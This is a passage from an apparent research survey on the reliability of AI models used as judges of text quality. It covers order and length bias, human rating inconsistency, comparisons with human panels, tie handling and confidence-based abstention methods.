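If order had no effect, swapping the responses would change the winner about as often as an identical repeat does. For GPT-4o-mini, nearly all the changes after a swap must therefore come from the order. For GPT-OSS-120b, randomness alone could account for more than half of them. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b reason before answering, and their reasoning can vary between runs of the same prompt.

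In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came last, it picked the first on 7% and the second on 26%.

Swap tests also show the highest accuracy a judge could have, without any human labels. If one summary in each pair is better, a judge that picks each one once when the order is swapped is right half the time. A judge that changes its winner on 53% of pairs can therefore be right at most 73% of the time, averaged over both orders. On close pairs, these errors reduce agreement with people only slightly. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 27% error rate at a gap of 0.5 lowers agreement by less than 7 points.

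Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs on which judges changed their verdicts were hardly more alike in wording and content than the other pairs. But nearly all the pairs were very similar, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Two summaries can also be similar in wording and still differ in quality, for instance if one gets a key fact wrong.

Some flip rates are too high for randomness to explain, since a judge that tossed a coin would pick the same position twice only 50% of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the same position twice on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-5.2 did on 55.6% in another. The position effect can almost always favor the same position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a position effect on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose the second summary both times on 794 pairs and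 the first both times on one.

The same judge can behave quite differently on other material. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had an order bias of only 4 percentage points on MT-Bench. They counted verdicts from both orders and measured how far the share won by the response in position A was from 50%.

The study covered 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. Two judges had a repeat reliability above 0.95 and an order bias above 10 points: Qwen 3 8B (0.992 and 19 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988 and 12.5 points). If there were no ties, a bias of 19 points would mean that one position won 69% of the verdicts, and that at least 38% of pairs went to that position in both orders. The high reliability is less surprising because the researchers set the temperature to zero. High reliability also doesn't have to come with a large order bias, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability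 of 0.977 and a bias of only 4 points.

The judges' order bias did not show in how often they agreed with people. On MT-Bench, with human ties excluded, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 82.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.9%, although their order biases were 12.5 and 0.2 points respectively. One likely reason is that order bias mostly decides close pairs, where even an unbiased judge would often disagree with a person's vote.

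### When a change of verdict does harm

If two responses are equally good, neither verdict is wrong, and a judge that has to pick one must do so on some basis other than quality. Zheng and colleagues point out that randomly assigning positions can address order bias when there are many comparisons. Each model then gets the favored position about half the time, so the bias cancels out of the win rates.

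That defense holds for true ties and for leans toward a position. It fails for a lean toward something that stays with the response, such as its length:

| How the judge chooses between equal responses | Same verdict on a repeat | Same winner after a swap | A model's win rate in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer | 100% | 100% | The share of pairs in which its response is longer |

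A judge that always picks the longer response passes both tests perfectly. If one model writes the longer response in 80% of ties, that model wins 80% of them, and running the judge more times or randomizing the order will not correct this.

In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons before the researchers equalized the lengths and 57% afterward. Longer summaries may also have contained more useful information, so the 74% may not be due entirely to bias. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench for any of their 21 judges.

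A judge's preference for one position skews the results when the order of the responses is fixed. If researchers had always shown GPT-4 the same GPT-3.5 run first in the MT-Bench test, and GPT-4's consistent verdicts had split evenly, that run would have won 62.5% of the comparisons, even though the same model wrote both sets of answers.

In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of AI video editing, the AI judges favored whichever video came first but gave highly consistent verdicts when the order stayed the same. To compare a judge with people, the researchers always showed it the human-edited video first and took the majority verdict of three runs. A majority vote can remove random changes, but not a bias that affects every run. Agreement rose to 66.1% on examples where both the three AI runs and the human votes were unanimous. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge is most consistent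 on clear-cut cases, but some of the unanimous AI verdicts may have come from the fixed order.

Near-ties are a problem even when the order of the responses is randomized. Suppose one model's response is slightly better in every pair, and the judge recognizes this in 60% of pairs but picks the first response in the rest. The better model wins 80% of comparisons instead of 100%. It still ranks higher, but its lead looks smaller and takes more comparisons to detect. If a developer uses the verdicts as training labels, 20% of them are wrong. A "tie" option could keep some of these arbitrary choices out of the data, if the judge uses it when it would otherwise pick the first response by default.

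### How often people repeat their own choices

People can be similarly unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF and explain some of their choices. On four of each person's 20 pairs, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. In 91% of these 200 cases, people did not mention the switch in their explanations. One participant chose between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the one they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched choice "choice blindness".

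The result does not mean that 91% of choices were arbitrary. The page showed only one response, unlabeled, so people had to remember which text they had picked. Some people wrote explanations that matched their original choice even though they hadn't reported a switch. Nine people never objected during the task but described the switch in a questionnaire afterward. Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, so the study can't show how often people would have reversed their preferences.

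Wu gave 15 AI judges a similar test by telling them they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted the false statement no more than 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Their earlier explanations were still in the conversation, which made the error easier to spot. Without those explanations, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu reports that judges accepted the false statement more often when their original preference was weak. But the study counts a preference as weak if the judge chose the response that the human label rejected, which measures disagreement with people rather than how close the two responses were in quality.

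In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated them again in the opposite order after a long delay. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and their two ratings never differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Preferences appear less stable. When Feng and colleagues applied their order-swap measure to people, the inconsistency rate reached 33% on complex tasks, so people may do no better than the strongest AI judges on difficult pairs.

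The most direct evidence on weak preferences comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of the 46 (74%) where they had called it much better. The samples are too small to be sure that the two rates differ. But people evidently change their minds often, and lasting differences in taste between people can't explain that.

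These rates imply a ceiling on how often any judge can match a person's choices, even if it knows their tastes. If people choose afresh each time and all pairs with the same grade are equally close, a person who repeats 59% of their choices picks their usual favorite about 71% of the time. For strong preferences, the figure is about 85%. The researchers considered slight preferences too inconsistent for testing and used only the strong ones. On those, a prompted AI judge with access to the person's information matched 59.6% of choices. People's inconsistency would then explain about 15 points of the judge's 40-point shortfall, and the judge's own errors would explain the other 25. Because the sample is small, the ceiling for strong preferences could be as low as 72%, which is still well above the judge's score.

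## Judges compared with panels of human raters

Swapping the order of the responses and repeating pairs can expose a judge's errors, but a perfectly consistent judge may still disagree with most people. A more direct test is to have several people rate each item, group the items by how much the raters agreed, and compare the judge with the raters within each group. If a judge often contradicts a unanimous panel, disagreement among the raters can't explain the mismatch. Disputed items are much harder to interpret, because selecting items on which raters disagreed makes those raters look unreliable.

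### Agreement in each consensus group

Elangovan and colleagues applied this design to about 10,000 inference questions. For each question, five people had read a sentence and a claim and said whether the claim follows from the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet answered each question 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common answer with the human majority.

| How the five people voted | Share of questions | Human-human agreement (alpha) | Judge and human majority (alpha) | Judge matches the majority |
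|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

By the overall figures, Claude was about as reliable as a person, but it disagreed with all five people on 11% of the questions where they were unanimous. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, made the same kind of mistake on a similar dataset. Given the sentence "Three women in dress suits walk by a building," all five people accepted that three women are traveling by foot, but the model answered that this claim neither follows from the sentence nor contradicts it.

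Human agreement on the disputed questions is low because the questions were sorted by how much people disagreed, and this makes Claude appear to do far better than people. When five people split three to two, only four of the ten pairs agree, which puts alpha close to zero however carefully they read. Claude has the easier task of matching the majority. When people are also scored against the majority, Claude has almost no lead in the most disputed group, where it sides with the majority 61% of the time and the average person does so 60% of the time.

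Claude's agreement with the majority fell by 28 points between the unanimous questions and the most disputed ones. Even a perfect judge would have shown some of that fall, because no judge can reliably predict a close vote.

Elangovan and colleagues showed that when human raters often disagree, even a program that answers at random can agree with them more than they agree with each other. They gave each item two artificial human labels, each 0 or 1, and varied the share of items on which the labels differed. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any third answer must match one of them. If they agree on only 20% of the items, the program still agrees with each of them about 50% of the time. The humans then have an alpha of about −0.6 and the program an alpha of about 0.

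People who answered by tossing coins would disagree on only half the items, so the program can beat people only in a set with more disputes than that. Sorting items by disagreement creates such a set. The program's weakness becomes obvious as the share of undisputed items grows. Similarly, on the inference questions, people's lead over three real judges grew as the researchers added more unanimous items.

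### MT-Bench regrouped by human votes

Most studies of this kind use ratings of single items, but Elangovan and colleagues also took the pairs of responses in MT-Bench that had at least three human votes and grouped them by how much the voters agreed. In the group they called split, between 60% and 80% of voters chose the most popular option, which could be "tie".

| Models compared | GPT-4 matches a unanimous vote | GPT-4 matches the majority of a split vote |
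|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | 85% of 26 pairs | 67% of 18 pairs |
| Claude and GPT-3.5 | 57% of 14 pairs | 76% of 21 pairs |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 91% of 11 pairs | 55% of 20 pairs |

The groups in the middle row are too small to support the apparent result that GPT-4 does better when people disagree. The 57% is eight matches out of 14, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 79%. The interval for 16 matches out of 21 is 55% to 89%.

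Across the three rows combined, GPT-4 matched 78% of the unanimous votes and 66% of the split ones, a difference of 12 points with a margin of error of about 17. Claude 3 Sonnet, judging the same pairs, matched 73% and 56%. Both judges did worse on split votes overall, as expected, but 110 pairs are too few to show how much worse.

Comparisons with single voters are even noisier. On the 20 split pairs between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Elangovan and colleagues report in one place that GPT-4 matched a randomly chosen voter 50% of the time and in another that it did so 30% of the time, presumably because they picked new voters at random.

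### The matched human baseline

A matched human baseline removes the part of a judge's apparent lead over individual raters that comes from scoring the judge against pooled ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* calculates this baseline by holding out each rater in turn and scoring that person against the median of the others.

They applied this to three software benchmarks, using the judge that had done best in each benchmark's original study. GPT-4-turbo had rated 1,163 short summaries of code, each also rated by three people. GPT-4 had rated 400 commit messages, which are developers' notes on changes to a program, each also rated by six people. Mistral Large had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code, each also rated by nine people.

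| What the raters scored | Human-human agreement | Held-out person and the others | Judge and pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Commit messages: why the change was made | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Python summaries: adequacy of content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the first two rows, the judge scores higher than human-human agreement but lower than the held-out person. People outscored the judge in all nine of the study's comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30, though the 0.12 lead on readability was not statistically significant.

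Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found the same distortion in 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On a criterion that raters could check, the scores of five AI judges had an average correlation of 0.42 with a single rater's scores and 0.52 with the average of three raters' scores. The correlation between two people was 0.47, so averaging the raters' scores alone moved the judges from below the human level to above it. When the researchers compared the judges and a held-out person with the same two raters, the person again had the higher correlation.

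Researchers can also decide whether a judge is good enough to replace people by comparing it with a held-out annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, left out each annotator in turn and counted how often the judge agreed with the others at least as well as the missing person did. A judge passed if it matched or beat at least half the annotators, after an allowance for the lower cost of AI labels. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with one or more of the prompts tried.

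That test requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in large datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead replaced one randomly chosen human rating per item with the judge's and measured how much agreement within the panel changed. With a standard prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. With the most successful of five prompting methods for each judge, the pass rate was 47%, although five attempts give a judge more chances to pass by luck.

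A judge passes this newer test if it raises disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, by no more than about 10%. Alpha can therefore drop further on tasks where people disagree more. For the standard panel size, it may drop by 0.01 if alpha among people is 0.9, and by 0.07 if it is 0.3. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because people then share too little judgment for a judge to match.

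### How sorting by disagreement favors the judge

Both tests use whole datasets, so they don't show whether a judge fails on clear items or disputed ones. Sorting the items by how much people agree would show that, but it makes even a matched baseline unfair to people. Suppose five people split three to two over a pair of responses. Holding out one of the three leaves a tie, and holding out one of the two leaves a three-to-one majority for the response that person rejected, so no held-out person can agree with a majority of the rest. A judge that picks at random will still match the five-person majority half the time, because its vote wasn't used to classify the pair as disputed.

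*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* includes two controls for this selection effect. In one, three raters sort the items and three others supply the human comparison. In the other, one rater takes the judge's place, the remaining raters sort the items, and the researchers check whether that one rater also appears to beat the panel.

The first control was possible for the commit messages. On the question of how well a message explains the reason for a change, the six raters' scores differed by at least two points, on a scale from 0 to 4, for half of the messages. GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label on these disputed messages was 0.63. Its lead over people depends almost entirely on the comparison:

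| Human comparison on disputed messages | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|
| Human-human agreement | 0.24 |
| Matched human baseline | 0.06 |
| Matched baseline, with separate raters sorting the messages | 0.03 |
| Held-out person and GPT-4 scored against the same five raters, who also sort the messages | −0.04 |

None of the last three figures differs reliably from zero. When the researchers compared GPT-4 with each rater individually, without pooling, it still had a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07. But that comparison doesn't control for selection, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 judges disputed messages better than people do.

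The code summaries had only three raters each, so they needed the second control. On adequacy of content, all three raters gave different scores to 23 Java summaries and 68 Python summaries. GPT-4-turbo led the matched human baseline by a large and statistically significant 0.43 in both languages. But the second control put a human rater in the judge's place and used disagreement between the other two raters to decide which summaries counted as disputed. That human rater led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Sorting by disagreement can therefore give an ordinary human rater a lead as large as GPT-4-turbo's original 0.43.

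### Larger shortfalls where people are unanimous

The judges' results on clear items are more damaging. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tested three newer models alongside the original judges, and all of them fell well short of people on items that every rater had scored the same:

| What the raters scored | Human consensus | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
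|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python summaries: adequacy | Unanimous | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Python summaries: adequacy | Disputed | −0.02 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Commit messages: what changed | Unanimous | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Commit messages: what changed | Disputed | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Commit messages: why | Unanimous | 1.00 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
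| Commit messages: why | Disputed | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

In the first two tasks, the judges' agreement with the pooled label fell on disputed items, but the human baseline fell further. The gap between judges and people was therefore generally widest on unanimous items, where human disagreement cannot explain it. There were exceptions. For example, when judging what a commit message said had changed, the original judge, GPT-4, trailed people by 0.13 on unanimous messages and by 0.20 on disputed ones.

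The larger shortfall on unanimous items shows that the judges make errors, or at least apply standards that none of the raters shared, on items where people found the answer clear. But the judges' error rate need not be higher on these items, because the same error rate lowers agreement more when the raters are unanimous, as the probability model showed.

The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, though, because the human score is 1.00 by definition when the raters are unanimous. A seventh rater might well have disagreed with the six. When the researchers used five raters to sort the commit messages into groups and scored the sixth against them, human agreement in the unanimous group was 0.93 on what had changed and 0.76 on why. GPT-4 was still significantly lower on both. On readability, where the group with the highest consensus required only five of the nine raters to agree, Mistral Large's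 shortfall fell from 0.27 to 0.13 under the same check and was no longer statistically significant.

The scores near zero in the fifth row of the table probably have more to do with skewed ratings. If nearly all unanimous messages received the same score, a few departures from it would be enough to bring alpha down to about zero. In the MT-Bench votes, for example, Claude 3 Sonnet matched people on 24 of the 26 unanimous pairs between Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, yet alpha was −0.02, because people chose GPT-3.5 in 24 of the pairs and Claude chose it in all 26. The low alpha means there is no evidence that Claude could spot the exceptions, even though it rarely disagreed with people.

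*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* also introduces a score that avoids this problem by measuring how many points apart two ratings are. For each item, let C be the average distance between two people's ratings, D the average distance between the judge and a person, and R the distance expected from a scorer who draws ratings at random in the proportions people use. Then

w = max(0, R − C)

human-ceiling agreement = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

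A judge that does no better than the random scorer gets 0, and one that is as close to people as they are to one another gets 1. For example, if three people give an item a 5 and random ratings would be two points away on average, a judge that gives it a 4 is half as far away as random ratings would be. The weight w is largest where people agree and drops to zero where they are further apart than random ratings would be.

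By this measure, the three newer models scored 0.75 to 0.80 on how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, and GPT-4 scored 0.87. Those results are well below the human level but much better than alphas near zero suggest. On the conciseness of Java summaries, the newer models scored between −0.32 and −0.42, which is worse than random. People were unanimous on 64% of those summaries, so the models evidently judged conciseness by a different standard.

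A judge that avoids the ends of a rating scale can also look worse on unanimous items, because people tend to agree most on very high and very low ratings. Elangovan and colleagues had Mistral Large 2 rate the coherence of 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. It gave almost no 5s, although the median human rating was 5 for about a quarter of the summaries. Its alpha with the human median was 0.35 on unanimous summaries and 0.55 on the most disputed ones, but its rank correlation with people was 0.62 and 0.57, respectively. Mistral therefore ranked the summaries about equally well in both groups. Giving low ratings would matter much less in a comparison of two responses, since it would affect both.

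Very large panels avoid most of the selection effect, since one person's answer barely changes which group an item falls into. Elangovan and colleagues examined Llama 3 70B's verdicts on the safety of 350 conversations, each rated by more than 100 people. The model matched the majority 34% of the time where at least 80% of people agreed, and matched the most common answer 43% of the time where that answer had 40% to 60% of the votes. Human disagreement can't explain the poor result on the conversations where people agreed most. The model may have had a different threshold for calling a conversation unsafe.

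Comparing whole criteria instead of sorted items is another way around the selection effect. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, judges' correlation with people was 0.42 on the criterion that raters could check, or 88% of people's correlation with one another (0.47). On whether the language was acceptable and whether an answer contained made-up content, the correlation between people fell to about 0.36, but the judges' correlation with people fell further, to between 0.21 and 0.24 (58% and 66% of the human level, respectively). The judges correlated with one another about as well as people did, so their departures from human opinion were largely shared, and more noise in the human ratings can't be the whole explanation for the drop.

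### Panels that compare pairs

There is much less evidence on pairs of responses. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* provides a small comparison in which five annotators and six judges assessed the same 120 pairs. Each annotator's chance-corrected agreement with the other four was between 0.30 and 0.41, averaging 0.34, while the judges scored between 0.21 and 0.32. The best judge was within the human range, and the others were at its lower edge or below it.

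The comparison isn't quite even. The annotators compared two answers directly, while each judge's verdict came from separate scores for the two answers, which led most of the judges to call more ties than people did. The researchers also excluded a sixth annotator who agreed less with the rest, which probably raised the human baseline a little. They didn't report the results by consensus group, so it's unclear whether the judges did worst on the clearest pairs.

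Unanimity is also weaker evidence of a clear answer when panels are small. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowd workers and two experts compared each pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Yet the two groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. A judge that always matched the crowd workers on these pairs would therefore disagree with the experts on almost a quarter of them. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited chose opposite winners in 8.5% of comparable cases.

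A judge's score on "unanimous" pairs can therefore depend on who was on the panel. All three open models that Jha tested as judges agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha also found that the crowd and expert majorities differed about as often for closely matched models (48% of pairs) as for models far apart in quality (51%). If human disagreement came mainly from small quality gaps, the rate should be higher for closely matched models. But the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs, so a tie-breaking rule decided many of the expert majorities, and the similarity between the two rates may partly reflect that rule.

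A judge can favor one kind of response on pairs that divide human raters. Zhang and colleagues looked at MultiPref pairs in which one response complied with a potentially harmful request, the other refused, and annotators disagreed about which was better. The judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If people split evenly on such pairs, the agreement rate wouldn't reveal this preference, but a developer who used the judge's verdicts as training labels could end up with a model that complies more readily.

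## Whether changing the question restores agreement

An AI judge sometimes agrees with people more often when researchers ask for its verdict in a different way. If the pairs and the human labels stay the same, the part of the shortfall that disappears must have come from the judge or from how researchers questioned it, not from disagreement between people. Any shortfall that remains may come from disagreement between people, but it may also come from a flaw shared by all the methods tried so far.

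Improvements in a judge's accuracy are also harder to see on close pairs, because each error lowers agreement less. In the probability model, a judge whose accuracy improves from 60% to 90% gains 27 percentage points of agreement with one person at a quality gap of 3, but only 7 points at a gap of 0.5.

### Coarse scores and false ties

Developers often generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one a judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and its choice counted as good if that response had a high stored quality score.

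Across all responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the stored ones. But most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, since some prompts drew weak responses from every model. Recognizing those prompts doesn't help with choosing a response. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The practical value of the judge is the share of the possible improvement that it captures:

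captured gain = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best responses − quality of random picks)

GPT-5 captured 21%. It picked the best response on 31.6% of prompts, where a random choice would do so on 25%.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. It gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs, but the stored scores were equal in only 16%, so at least half of all pairs were false ties. Suppose four responses have a true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the developer has to pick at random and gets an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90.

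Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly removed most of these ties. In a separate test of choosing the better response in each of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the captured gain rose from 21% to 61%. The 61% is inflated because 500 pairs included a deliberately bad response. But if both methods got all of those pairs right, agreement on the rest still rose from about 57% to 79%, counting each tie as half right.

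Direct comparison did not help in a stricter test with four responses per prompt. GPT-4.1-mini captured 26% of the possible gain when it scored the responses separately and 12% when it compared all six pairs. GPT-5 captured 80% and 69%, respectively. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's 80% is hard to reconcile with its 21% in the main test. In an analysis of incomplete comparisons on 3,741 prompts, direct comparison did better, 51% to 21%. Its benefit seems to depend on the judge and the task.

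The stored scores may not reflect human opinion at all. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same collection of prompts and responses, with reference scores from GPT-5. If the scores are the same, human disagreement did not contribute to the shortfall, and the false ties are a failure of the scoring method. But GPT-5's judgments would then have been compared with its own earlier scores, so the results would not measure how often it agrees with people.

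### Using the whole distribution of scores

Breaking a tie improves a choice only if the tiebreaker contains information about quality. On 500 of the prompts, averaging five scores for each response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Adjusting the scores of five judges for response length also broke ties, which raised the captured gain by 2.6 points on average. However, the adjustment made the judges 3.7 points worse at picking the better of two responses.

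A better source of information is the probability a model assigns to each possible score before it outputs one. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using a judge's average score with using its most likely score. It tested four judges on MT-Bench and RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferred answers. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses separately, without first writing an explanation, using the average raised its accuracy from 84% to 88%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 72% to 79%.

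Nearly all of that improvement came from breaking false ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and using the averages gave the right response in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking the ties adds almost 4 points. The same calculation gives nearly 7 points for Llama, whose most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs.

A finer scale helped less reliably. When Wang and colleagues replaced a nine-point scale with a 99-point one, ties between the most likely scores fell to 24% for Llama but rose slightly for GPT-4o, to 20%. Asking the judge for an explanation first often made the results worse, because the judge then put nearly all its probability on one score. With averaged scores, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

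These gains are evidence that AI judges get some fairly clear pairs wrong. The MT-Bench accuracy figures cover only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs where the human votes were unanimous, so they can't show how much agreement the method would recover on pairs that divide people.

### Training a judge on people's choices

A judge may also disagree with people because it doesn't know what they prefer or when they would call a tie. *LLMAdBench* tests this with pairs that contain the same answer and the same advertisement, placed at different points. People chose version A, version B or "tie" on six questions, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on choices from 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest:

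| Judge | Ads marked as sponsored | Ads not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Best of eight untrained leading models | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The trained judge also beat a majority vote of the eight leading models. Since all the judges were scored against the same human labels, at least part of the leading models' shortfall was avoidable.

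The small model learned, in large part, when people call a tie. The accuracy figures imply that people called ties on about 17% to 20% of the test questions. GPT-5.4 matched fewer than 4% of those ties, although its instructions were to choose "tie" when the difference was minor or it was unsure. The small model matched 21% of them when ads were marked and 53% when they weren't. Its extra matches on ties account for its entire lead over GPT-5.4, which agreed with people slightly more often than the small model did when people named a winner.

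Training also taught the model which version people would choose. When ads were marked, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched more human ties than the trained judge did, but when people picked a winner, it agreed with them only about 54% of the time, compared with 58% for the trained judge. Most untrained judges preferred the ad at the end whether or not it was marked, while people preferred it there only when it was marked and otherwise preferred it late in the answer. A judge that doesn't account for this difference will disagree with people even if it reads every response carefully.

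The trained judge still failed to match 44% to 49% of the labels. *LLMAdBench* gives no ceiling for human performance on individual choices, so we can't tell how many of those labels a better judge could have matched.

The statistical correction by Maia Polo and colleagues uses a small set of human labels to estimate separate thresholds at which people and the judge call a tie. It improved predictions on new items even without information about length or style. A developer can apply it to a judge that is available only through a commercial service and can't be retrained.

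### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can also answer only when it is confident, leaving the other pairs to a stronger judge or to people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turn this into a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority. The method then tests the judge on a few hundred pairs with human labels, starting with only its most confident verdicts. It gradually lowers the confidence threshold and stops before the upper limit of the estimated disagreement rate passes 10%. For a target of 1 − α, the guarantee is

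P(judge agrees with the human majority, given that it answers) ≥ 1 − α

In the experiments, the method could fail to deliver this for at most 10% of the possible sets of labeled pairs.

The method needs a good measure of confidence, because judges tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them. The probability GPT-4 Turbo gave its own verdicts was off by an average of 22 percentage points on one dataset. Jung and colleagues reduced this to 9.5 points by asking for each verdict five times, with example choices from a different annotator each time, and averaging the results. Accuracy rose only from 72.4% to 73.4%. Examples with random labels reduced the error to 11.3 points, so most of the improvement came from combining several prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

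To save money, the researchers started with a small model, Mistral 7B, and passed a pair to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 Turbo only if the previous judge's confidence was too low. On Reddit summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the system answered 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 Turbo never met the target when it had to answer every pair. When it answered only if its stated probability was at least 90%, it covered 89.6% of pairs but met the target in 42% of runs. On a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, the system agreed with people more than 80% of the time while answering 79.1% of pairs. The two cheaper judges handled 88% of the pairs it answered.

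Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a confidence measure that accounts for order bias. They ask for the probability that response A is better in both orders and average the two answers. If the judge gives A a 95% chance when it comes first and 5% when it comes second, the average is 50%, so the judge counts as completely unsure. The uncertainty score is

uncertainty = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

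where p̄ is the average probability. It is largest when p̄ is 50%.

The method again uses a set of human-labeled pairs to choose the threshold. For a 10% error target, it would allow at most nine errors in 100 accepted verdicts, leaving a small margin for new pairs. On three datasets, the measured error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker than the one in *Trust or Escalate* because it holds on average over possible sets of labeled pairs. An individual set may therefore produce a threshold that is too lenient.

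Neither method makes the judge better at the pairs it skips. If a judge agrees with people on 78% of all pairs, but answers only 56% of them and agrees with people on 90% of those, it would have agreed on only about 63% of the rest. Jung and colleagues found that the skipped pairs tended to be pairs that people also considered subjective, so abstention removes many pairs where high agreement may be impossible.

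Skipping close pairs can also distort a comparison between models. If one model wins 60% of comparisons by small margins and loses the other 40% by large ones, it will lose every comparison decided by a judge that answers only clear-cut pairs.

The guarantees also hold only if new pairs resemble the labeled ones. A threshold set on responses from models of very different strength may be too lenient for two closely matched models. Landesberg and Narayan found a similar problem when they adjusted a cheap judge's scores to match their reference scores. The adjustment worked for three models similar to the one they had used to fit it, but the adjusted scores for a deliberately unhelpful model were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Badshah and colleagues left out every pair that people had called a tie, so their guarantee doesn't cover some of the closest pairs.

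### Choosing which pairs to send to people

Sending every uncertain pair to a person can waste human labels. At a quality gap of 0.5, one more human vote has only a 62% chance of favoring the response that most people prefer. Human labels are more useful for pairs where people would agree but the judge can't identify the better response.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate these cases. The method starts with the judge's prediction of how people will answer and updates it with any human labels already collected. It then estimates how much of the remaining uncertainty comes from expected disagreement between people and how much from the judge's lack of information. Only the second part shrinks as more labels arrive.

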